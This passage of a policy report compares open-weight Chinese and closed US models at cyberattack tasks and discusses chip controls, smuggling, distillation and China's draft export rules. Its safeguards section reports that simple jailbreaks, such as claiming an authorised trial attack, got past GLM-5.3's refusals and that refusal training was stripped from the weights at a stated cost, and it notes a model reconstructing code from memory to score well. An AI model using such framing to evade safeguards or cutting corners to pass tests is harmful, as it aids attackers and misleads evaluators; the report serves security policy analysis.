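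On the simulated network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. In AISI's April report, Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22. Closed models therefore passed Kimi K3's level between February and April, so Kimi K3 trails them by three to five months.

Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its 10 attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it initial access. With only 10 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The best closed models had succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

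### GLM-5.3: close to Mythos or still well behind?

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company had trained it specifically to find flaws by having it practise on hacking tasks. Several testers measured how far it trailed closed models, and their results seem inconsistent.

Z.ai reported that its model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, narrowly beating the 83.8% of Anthropic's best model, Mythos 5. The journalists Baptista and Chen, who covered the results, noted that nobody had independently verified them. CyberGym describes 1,507 old software flaws to a model, which has to write an input for each that crashes the program. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes the test as essentially saturated, meaning that leading models score about as high as its faulty questions allow. Such a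 small gap therefore shows little about which model is better at hacking.

On harder tasks, Z.ai itself reported a clear gap. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. In a timed test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and Mythos 5 completed 181. After six hours, the totals were 130 and 247. Extra time helped Mythos 5 more, so the apparent gap depends partly on how long the test lasts.

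Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* compares GLM-5.3 with the April version of Mythos Preview. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (about 12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (about 14%). Chance alone could easily produce a difference that small. Anthropic also ran 100 of its own tasks, in which a model has to take control of a compiled program. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed every one.

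These results suggest that GLM-5.3 reached Mythos Preview's level at exploiting browser flaws about four months after Anthropic announced it. However, Mythos Preview's 14% is surprisingly low, given that the leading closed models in the Kimi K3 test achieved code execution on almost half of the same flaws. Some of those models may have been newer and stronger. The settings also matter, since CAISI allowed 300 messages per task and used an option that nudges the model along. If Anthropic's settings held both models back, they may have hidden part of Mythos Preview's lead.

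CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. IlSoftware.it's *Anthropic* reports that CAISI used four tests, including SEC-Bench Pro, on which GLM-5.3 scored 40.4%, and ExploitGym, on which it scored 9.4%. On the combined index, CAISI put the model about four months behind leading US systems. CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Anthropic's own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), quotes that judgement.

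The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 a harder test, with 13 scenarios that each required it to plan and carry out an attack in several stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model. It moved between machines, set up alternative connections and repaired its own scripts when they failed. Irregular had first seen the same kind of progress in closed models eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2.

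GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 scenarios in a separate assessment, but The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* notes that the tests weren't identical. For Anthropic's models, Irregular's results instead give the share of all attempts that succeeded, which was 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios, or 23%, but a scenario counted as complete after a single success. If each scenario had the same number of attempts, at most 23% of GLM-5.3's attempts succeeded, and probably fewer. So GLM-5.3 seems to trail Mythos Preview at long attacks, although the two matched on single browser exploits.

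The research group Epoch AI has a less alarming estimate. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model in the group's index of hacking tests, scores where closed models did 6 to 7 months earlier. As of August, that means the level of closed models in January or February, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

| Open model | Evidence | Lag |
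|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, simulated network | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, combined index | 4 months |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, average steps on the simulated network | 3 to 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI's combined index, as reported by The Straits Times | About 4 months |
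| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's browser exploits, as reported by Kumari | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's combined index, from Barry | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the jump that closed models made in April. An open model that scores between the closed models of February and April can be rated four months behind or nearly seven, depending on how the tester treats the gap between them. The mix of tests also matters, because open models have mostly done best on short tasks with a clear goal, as GLM-5.2 did in Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

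Models' memory of public code can also distort the scores. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which in some cases gave it an early clue. A model helping an attacker look for a zero-day has no correct version to remember. Closed models also reconstruct code from memory, so it is unclear whether this makes the lag look shorter or longer. On standard coding tests, though, Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between two of Opus 4.6's successors, but when CAISI used an unpublished programming test, GLM-5.2 did much worse than Opus 4.6.

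### Is the lag stable?

In June 2026, before GLM-5.3 existed, Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking tests to check whether Mythos Preview was a real jump. The best models' scores had risen along a fairly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received was stronger than GPT-5.5, though some people had argued that it was no better. Epoch AI explains that several of the published scores came from an early version, which was about equal to GPT-5.5. Many of the older tests were also too easy to show the stronger version's advantage.

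A jump like this should lengthen the lag if open models keep improving at the old pace. On the old trend, closed models would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November 2026. An open model four months behind that trend would get there in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview. With Epoch AI's interval, the open model could get there anywhere from November 2026 to September 2027.

If CAISI and Anthropic are right about GLM-5.3, an open model reached that level in August 2026, earlier than any of those dates, so open models have made a jump of their own. Barry's estimate would instead put GLM-5.3 still at the level of early 2026, in which case the lag could grow until some open model matches Mythos Preview. The truth is probably between the two. GLM-5.3 can write complete exploits of a kind that Opus 4.6 could not, so it has closed at least part of the gap, but it remains less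 reliable in long attacks. A planner who assumed that the jump would give defenders most of a year would have been too optimistic about exploit-writing.

The lag may be even shorter for finding flaws. Epoch AI is confident that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but not that it was a large advance in finding them. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits, so some of the rise may be due to more searching. The security startup AISLE says that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines, and Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms, which saves people time.

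*chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports an independent test in which the open model GLM 5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, beat the closed model Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting flaws that the testers had already discovered themselves. One of these flaws let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. The test was small and private, so it is weak evidence about the general lag, but it shows that an attacker who cares about one kind of target may not have to wait for open models to catch up.

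The difference in ability between open and closed models can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. AISI estimated in February that the length of task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind the leader could complete tasks about 55% as long, and one seven months behind about 36%. If progress speeds up, those percentages fall for the same lag.

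### Alarms, human skill and better tools

AISI's simulated network has no defenders and no penalties for setting off alarms. Its designers also built in a route to the target, which a real network may not have. None of these tests measured how well models avoid detection. If closed models are better at it, open-weight models' lag against well-defended targets is longer than the tests suggest.

Most of the tests also make a model work alone, but real attackers can help it. In another of Anthropic's experiments, researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, public information about two known flaws, one of them recently disclosed in Chrome. Kumari reports that the model chained the flaws into an exploit after eight hours of work and 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. The lag is probably shorter for an expert who can put the model back on track than for a beginner who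 needs it to do everything.

A beginner may also struggle to run the larger models. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion weights, and CAISI ran it on rented data-centre chips. Most beginners would have to use somebody else's service, whose operator could monitor them and close their accounts.

Testers also differ in how hard they work to get the best out of a model, which they call elicitation. AISI made no special effort to do this for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes two outside tests that show how much the software around a model, called a harness, can matter. The security company Semgrep tested how well models spot pages that show users other people's data, using a score that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, ahead of two set-ups of Claude Code at 37%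 and 28%, but Semgrep's purpose-built system scored 53% to 61%. In a test by the company Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 puzzles, and Claude Opus in Graphistry's own harness solved 35. An attacker with a good harness might gain more from improving it than from waiting for the next model.

### The gap once filters are on

CAISI switched off the US models' filters to measure their full capabilities, but attackers using the public versions face those filters. When Claude Fable 5's filter blocks them, they get Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% on ExploitBench, while Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. The scores come from different testers and may not be comparable. Still, GLM-5.3 may already be the best exploit-writing model available to an attacker without vetted access or a good jailbreak, in which case open-weight models don't trail closed ones for that attacker.

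GLM-5.3's safeguards are a small obstacle. Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their filters on. Telling GLM-5.3 that the work was an authorised trial attack had the lowest success rate, 64%, according to IlSoftware.it. Anthropic's researchers also altered the weights to remove most of the refusal training, without much loss of general ability. This took about 2,200 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and $4,400 worth of tokens. Afterwards the model refused only 2% to 3% of two standard sets of harmful questions. Anthropic estimates that an experienced group would need only about 600 GPU-hours.

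## Trade and enforcement records: chips, cloud access and copying through outputs

In 2026 the best open-weight models came from China, and testers mostly put them four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. The US government has tried to keep Chinese developers behind by limiting their supply of AI chips. How much of the lag these limits explain depends on how many chips reached China anyway, and on how much a developer can gain without new chips by training an old model further or copying an American one.

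### How a chip shortage becomes a delay

An attacker can run a trained model on a few chips, so chip controls work mainly by slowing the companies that build substitute models. A developer with fewer chips has to train a smaller model or take longer.

The length of the delay depends on how fast training gets cheaper. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, and a follower has a fraction f of the leader's computing. The follower then reaches each level later than the leader by

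delay in years = log(1/f) ÷ log(g)

| Follower's share of the leader's computing | Delay if the need halves each year | Delay if the need falls to a quarter each year |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6 months | 3 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 6 months |
| 10% | 40 months | 20 months |

The cost of training the image classifier described in the theory section fell from over $1,000 to $5 in four years, almost a factor of four each year. Some of the drop came from better chips, which the controls withhold, so costs probably fall more slowly for a Chinese developer. The formula also assumes that developers don't copy each other and that budgets stay fixed, but the delays get shorter if budgets grow.

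McGuire, the former White House official, hoped to stretch the lag from 7 months to 18. By this formula, adding those 11 months would require controls to take away roughly half to three-quarters of the computing that Chinese developers would otherwise have.

### What Washington licensed and Beijing held back

American policy has loosened as well as tightened since 2022, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO* and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026):

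| Date | US decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts sales of advanced chips to China |
| October 2023 | Covers chips that Nvidia and others had designed to fall just under the limits, and sales to Chinese companies' branches abroad |
| January 2025 | Extends licensing to the whole world; the next administration announces in May that it won't enforce this |
| January 2026 | Considers licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of normally refusing them |
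| November 2026 | Restricts chips for foreign data centres that rent computing to Chinese companies |

The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips. Under the January 2026 terms, exporters can send China at most half as many chips as they ship to American customers. An independent US laboratory has to test the chips, which are also subject to a 25% tariff. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US government approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies.

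Far fewer seem to have reached the mainland, because the Chinese government wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had to keep most of their allowance, up to 100,000 chips each, outside mainland China. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong and still needed Beijing's permission.

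Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation, which also includes the weaker H20. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, Nvidia gave no reason for the change and had sold China $2.4 billion worth of these chips in the previous quarter.

### Smuggled chips

Allen told a House of Representatives committee in *Written Testimony* that large-scale smuggling of Nvidia's H100 chip was under way by early 2024. He cites journalists who interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

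The largest prosecution concerns servers from a US manufacturer, widely believed to be Super Micro. Prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of these servers in 2024 and 2025, and that the conspirators sent servers on to China in unmarked boxes. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports that two brokers allegedly prepared a warehouse for a government inspection by setting out thousands of dummy servers and using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto them. One of the brokers, Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty to four charges, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. A co-founder of Super Micro and a manager in its Taiwan office also face charges, which have not been proved. The company is not a defendant.

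In October 2026 the FBI arrested Greg Lui, who owns a technology company in California. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) accuses him of using false paperwork to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China through third countries, and an FBI official said the Chinese government was a buyer. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* dates the alleged shipments to 2023 and 2024. If the charges are true, the buyers had the servers for about two years before the arrest, much longer than the lag between open and closed models. Prosecution may deter other smugglers, but it doesn't recover the chips or undo any training done on them.

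Researchers count smuggled chips in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak number of operations per second by that of an H100. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and news reports that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected smuggling, it estimates with 90% confidence that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's computing. The low estimate would be about a fifth, and the high estimate more than half.

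Other evidence also points to a large trade, though none of it is precise:

- For 2024 alone, CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025) gives a range from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand.
- The report behind that estimate, by CNAS (2025), a think tank, found 132 advertisements for controlled chips on three Chinese websites. They implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but the think tank calls these data "patchy and likely unreliable".
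- China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the difference, although trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons.

An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so the H200s waiting in Hong Kong represented nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate for everything smuggled through 2025. Part of China's shortage in late 2026 resulted from Beijing's own choice rather than American controls.

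### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could train on chips without smuggling them by renting time on chips in places such as Malaysia and Singapore. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) identifies this as the gap the new rule is meant to close. Data centres abroad supply roughly 30% of Chinese companies' AI computing, according to an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected this rented computing to grow from about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027.

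The BIS rule on remote access to US AI chips abroad took effect on 19 November 2026. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed BIS to write it, according to BIS (2026). BIS had long treated renting out computing as a service outside export law, so the rule controls the chips instead. Exporters need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that gives more than a set amount of computing to companies from China or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

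Several provisions make the rule harder to evade:

- Operators can't escape the limit by dividing chips among linked data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that those already above it have 90 days to get a licence.
- A data centre that starts renting to Chinese companies later needs permission for that change of use, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
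- If a data centre won't say who owns its customers, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.
- Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence.

The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content. It also doesn't seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, because it controls exports and transfers abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, which was still before Congress in the summer, would give BIS clearer power over such rentals.

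Enforcement depends on finding out who owns a customer. A CBS investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A seller who checked only where such a company was based would have missed its Chinese ownership.

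The rule won't stop attackers from running a model that already exists. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.2's 753 billion weights fit in the memory of a single server with eight H200s, which is about 1% of the limit. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes a program that slowly runs GLM-5.2 on a computer with about 25 gigabytes of memory by reading most of the weights from disk as needed. In the same rule, BIS deleted the control-list entry for closed models' weights, an entry it had never enforced.

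### How short of computing Chinese developers are

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the rule could make a future model take longer to develop. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. Alibaba's chief executive said a day later that the company might scale back its plans for data centres. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. Tencent and Alibaba might gain from blaming Washington for slow progress, but the bankers' hesitation suggests the disruption is real.

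If Chinese developers lost all their rented computing power and couldn't replace it, they would keep about 70% of their total. In the table above, that adds three to six months to the lag. The effect will probably be smaller at first, because some operators may get licences and others will cheat. It could grow in 2027, when the developers had expected to rent much more.

The rule may hit the makers of open-weight models hardest. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, expects start-ups such as Moonshot to suffer most, because they would have to rent from larger Chinese rivals.

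The controls have also helped Chinese chipmakers find customers. A scholar who advises the Chinese government told The Straits Times that he saw the American curbs as "a window period to grow ourselves". American limits on encryption exports similarly helped the German company Brokat. But Beijing had wanted independence from American chips for years, and its own import limits also steered buyers to Chinese products.

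Demand alone can't increase the supply of Chinese chips. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes part of this shortage to American controls on chipmaking equipment, which make large-scale production more expensive for China. It also describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. Huawei can link hundreds of its chips into a system that rivals one of Nvidia's on some measures, but the system costs $8 million and uses up chips that are already scarce.

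For the next year or two, the controls therefore probably hurt Chinese developers more than better Chinese chips help them. That could change if SMIC manages to expand. The policy may not last, either. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that President Trump suggested selling China Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years.

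### Why hacking skill may need less computing

Developers first train a base model to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. In the second stage, post-training, the model practises particular tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Hacking suits this kind of practice because a computer can check the result, for example by detecting whether the target program crashed.

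According to noze, Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all of the improvement came from post-training. By Z.ai's count, GLM-5.3 completed 105 (12%) of the 869 exploit-writing tasks in ExploitGym, up from 29 (3%) for GLM-5.2, which was announced two months earlier. CAISI's own figure of 9.4% suggests that most of the improvement is real.

This weakens the case for using chip controls to limit hacking skill in particular. A new rule can delay the next base model, but developers can keep improving the ones they already have. GLM-5.2's weights are public, so other groups could improve it too.

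But Z.ai's statement doesn't show that the improvement took little computing, because what the company calls "scaling" post-training can mean using a lot of computing for practice. There may also be a limit to how much a given base model can learn. On the same test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 216 tasks, about twice as many as GLM-5.3.

### How distillation works

A developer with few chips can also save computing by copying. It doesn't need to see the weights of the model it copies, known as the teacher, because it works from the teacher's answers:

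1. It writes a large set of requests for the skills it wants, such as repairing code or using tools.
2. It sends them to the teacher, usually through many accounts so that none of them stands out.
3. It throws away bad answers, for example programs that fail their tests.
4. It trains its own model, the student, on the rest. The student estimates how likely each next token of a stored answer is, and training adjusts its weights to make that token more likely.
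5. It tests the student and goes back to the teacher for whatever the student still does badly.

The student skips much of the teacher's trial and error. In this process it can learn only from answers the teacher gave, so a filter that blocks exploits also keeps them out of the student's training data.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

On 23 April 2026 a White House memorandum accused foreign actors of distilling American models without permission. According to the memorandum, the resulting models cost far less to make, but they appear comparable only on selected tests and "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted in Lebovic, 2026, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*).

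Anthropic accused Moonshot and Alibaba of each using thousands of accounts to collect Claude's answers. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable's answers and of having access to Nvidia's export-controlled GB300 chips, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Anthropic competes with both companies, and the public evidence doesn't show how much either gained.

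Fable 5 had been on public sale for only about 18 days in total when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Moonshot could have collected Fable's answers for a last round of training in that time, but it could hardly have built the whole model from them. It may have used older Claude models for longer.

### How much hacking ability carries over

The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but completed none of ExploitBench's browser exploits. Anthropic's filter may have kept exploit-writing out of the answers that Moonshot collected. If so, the filter protects against copying as well as direct misuse. But Moonshot may instead have given its model little practice at exploits. GLM-5.2 also completed none of the browser exploits.

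In Lebovic's private test of ten trial attacks, GLM-5.1 beat Claude Opus 4.6, the model Z.ai had allegedly distilled it from. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, another alleged copy, also regularly beat Opus 4.6. A small Qwen model, which can run on a laptop when compressed, beat Opus 4.6 in some of the attacks. Two newer closed models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, still beat GLM-5.1.

The test is good evidence against the memorandum's claim that copies are always worse, although ten tasks are too few to rank the models precisely and nobody has proved the alleged copying. A copy can overtake the original because its developer keeps training it. The developer could use the original's harmless answers to train the copy in programming and tool use, then train it in hacking, using tasks that a computer can check. A filter that blocks exploits would slow this only a little.

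Anthropic's own changes may also help copiers. Fable 5.1 now looks for flaws in source code for any customer, so copiers can collect those answers to train their own models.

### Countermeasures and proposed laws

Developers can look for distillation in their traffic and ban the accounts responsible. Fable 5 has a filter for this purpose. Developers can also show customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, which gives a model trained on the outputs less to learn from.

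These measures make copying harder by increasing the number of accounts a distiller needs. If a distiller needs a million answers and gets 200 from each account before a ban, it needs 5,000 accounts, about as many as Anthropic attributed to Moonshot or Alibaba. If the developer bans each account after 20 answers, the distiller needs 50,000. That would be a serious obstacle for a small company, though a proxy service could spread the cost over many customers.

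Vetted access seems to protect models from copying better than public access does, since Anthropic had found no attempts to distil the Mythos models by September. Approved organisations send far fewer requests than the general public, so bulk copying should be easier to notice.

Bills in Congress focus on chips. The Chip Security Act is among several export-control bills that might be added to the annual defence bill in December. Lawmakers have proposed requiring chips to report which country they are in and sellers to report diversion. Nvidia already offers optional location checks but opposes making them compulsory. Compulsory checks could have exposed the dummy servers, because the real ones would have stopped reporting from the warehouse or started reporting from China.

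The MATCH Act would press the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their own limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China. It would work more slowly than a ban on chips, since SMIC could keep using the machines it already has. But Chinese chipmakers would find it harder to replace the chips that American controls block.

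## The conduct of other suppliers: China's draft controls and its developers' restraint

US export law can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing the weights of a model it trained in China. The Chinese government and a few Chinese companies therefore largely determine whether hostile actors can download a substitute for the restricted American models. They used to favour release. In July 2026 an official said that Chinese open-source models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times (Global Times, *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion*, 2026). But between August and November, four leading Chinese developers delayed or withheld weights, or weakened their models' hacking skills, and the government drafted its own export controls.

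### What Announcement No. 48 proposes

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce, 商务部 (2026), and its Ministry of Science and Technology proposed, in Announcement No. 48, adding 40 technologies to a list of technologies that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power.

China's draft would ban exports of 14 technologies, including AI that writes malicious code and keeps altering it, according to Commerce Ministry answers reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Exports of the other 26, including AI-assisted searches for software flaws, would need licences. Defenders also have to search for flaws, so it makes sense to control such searches less strictly than malware.

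It isn't clear whether the ban would cover general models that can write malware when asked, or only tools built to do so. The broad reading would cover nearly every capable coding model. The ministry says most AI technology will remain free to export, which suggests it intends the narrow reading.

The draft would also require licences to export the weights and other core technology of leading models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists three thresholds, any one of which is enough:

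- at least 10^26 calculations in training
- at least 2 trillion parameters (weights)
- a place in the world's top 10 on a public ranking of, for example, overall performance, a specialised skill, usage or safety

Accounts differ on how training data affects the rule's coverage. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says the rule covers such models if developers trained them on "important data", a Chinese legal term for data whose leak might endanger national security, the economy or public safety. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists training on such data as a separate ground for control.

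The two size thresholds are a poor test of a model's hacking ability. According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by 20 October had used more than about a fifth of the 10^26 calculations. Four models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, had more than 2 trillion parameters. But GLM-5.3, which the US government's testers called the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, has only 753 billion. No DeepSeek model reached 2 trillion either, though DeepSeek was the main model in several of the Chinese hacking campaigns.

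Only the ranking threshold could cover these models, and it is vague. The draft doesn't specify whose rankings count, and rankings often differ. Officials could use that vagueness to control a small model that is very good at hacking, but also almost any other model they chose.

### Whether publishing weights counts as an export

The draft controls the transfer of a model much more than its use, as The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) points out. The ministry's answers give this treatment for a model above one of the thresholds:

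| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Published the weights before the rule | Outside the controls |
| Publishes new weights | Export, with an automatic licence |
| Installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Export, possibly with an automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Export, normally with a licence |
| Sells access through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the controls |

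So publishing new weights would count as an export, but the government means to approve it almost as soon as the developer reports it. Weights that are already public remain exempt from controls, as they do under US law. China says that a foreigner's use of a Chinese model online is not an export, whereas in June the US Commerce Department treated a foreigner's use of Claude Fable 5, a hosted model, as one.

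The registration duty has applied since 16 October and lasts until the revised list takes effect. A company must register if it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. The ministry can also order companies to register in other cases. Each company must judge for itself whether its technology is on the list. When it registers, it reports who will receive the technology, where, for what use and at roughly what price. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such a duty in earlier revisions and thinks Beijing is collecting data before it decides what to license.

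Registration has not kept new open models off the internet. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and then released technology as open source, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, which cites an account run by the state broadcaster. The draft may even have brought some releases forward. ChinaTalk notes that developers have a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final, because published technology is exempt.

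Comments closed on 15 November. The journalists Ding and Anderson still described the list as a draft that month, and the announcement gives no date for a final version.

The exemption also limits how far the proposed ban on malware tools could restrict ARTEX, the free Chinese program that runs attacks with whatever model the user chooses. Its author published it before the draft appeared. 联合早报's *专家：AI加快网安攻防 全球恐掀“漏洞海啸”* reports that by late October, Microsoft had seen three hackers from different regions using it against hundreds of companies.

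### What four developers held back

In August, two months before the draft controls, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but withheld the weights for about two weeks while it ran safety checks and gave selected partners early access. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before. Z.ai also promised to restrict the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users and to audit selected open-source projects.

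Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai used some of the delay to warn organisations about flaws in their systems. The warnings help, but even fast-moving defenders would repair only about a tenth of their remaining flaws in two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrail with the lasting identity checks at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Alibaba went further and released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. This is the only one of the four decisions that keeps a whole model out of attackers' hands, at least until someone steals or copies it. Alibaba's earlier Qwen models, which are among the most downloaded in the world, remain available.

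Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. That month, its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said models' cyber abilities would reach a threshold "where it's actually possible to do harm".

Moonshot has given the most detail. It removed cyber-related data from the text used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro and from the practice tasks it used later, but kept general programming skills. The Indian Express reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody has independently verified the scores. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by 4 November.

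The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. How much that would hinder an attacker depends on why the model fails. If it fails at random, an attacker who tries twice has a 96% chance of at least one success, which is better than a single try with the model before the removal. If it always fails at the same hard tasks, more attempts won't help, and those tasks may be the ones a serious attacker cares about.

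K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor on the test, so Moonshot slowed the growth of its open models' hacking ability but did not reverse it. The company says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This aim would still allow it to publish a model as good at hacking as the best closed one.

### Whether users can put the skill back

Removing training data should be harder to undo than refusal training, because someone would have to teach the model the missing skill. A model trained to refuse still has the skill, which is why Anthropic's researchers could unlock GLM-5.3 with so few resources.

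Z.ai's work suggests that a capable team could restore K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits, since GLM-5.3 got better at writing them through further training of an older base model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* argues that Z.ai aimed mainly at finding flaws, and that much of the model's skill at exploiting them was a by-product. If so, a user who trains K3.1 Pro further on ordinary security work may restore its exploit-writing without trying to. Practice material is easy to find, because tests such as CyberGym consist of old flaws.

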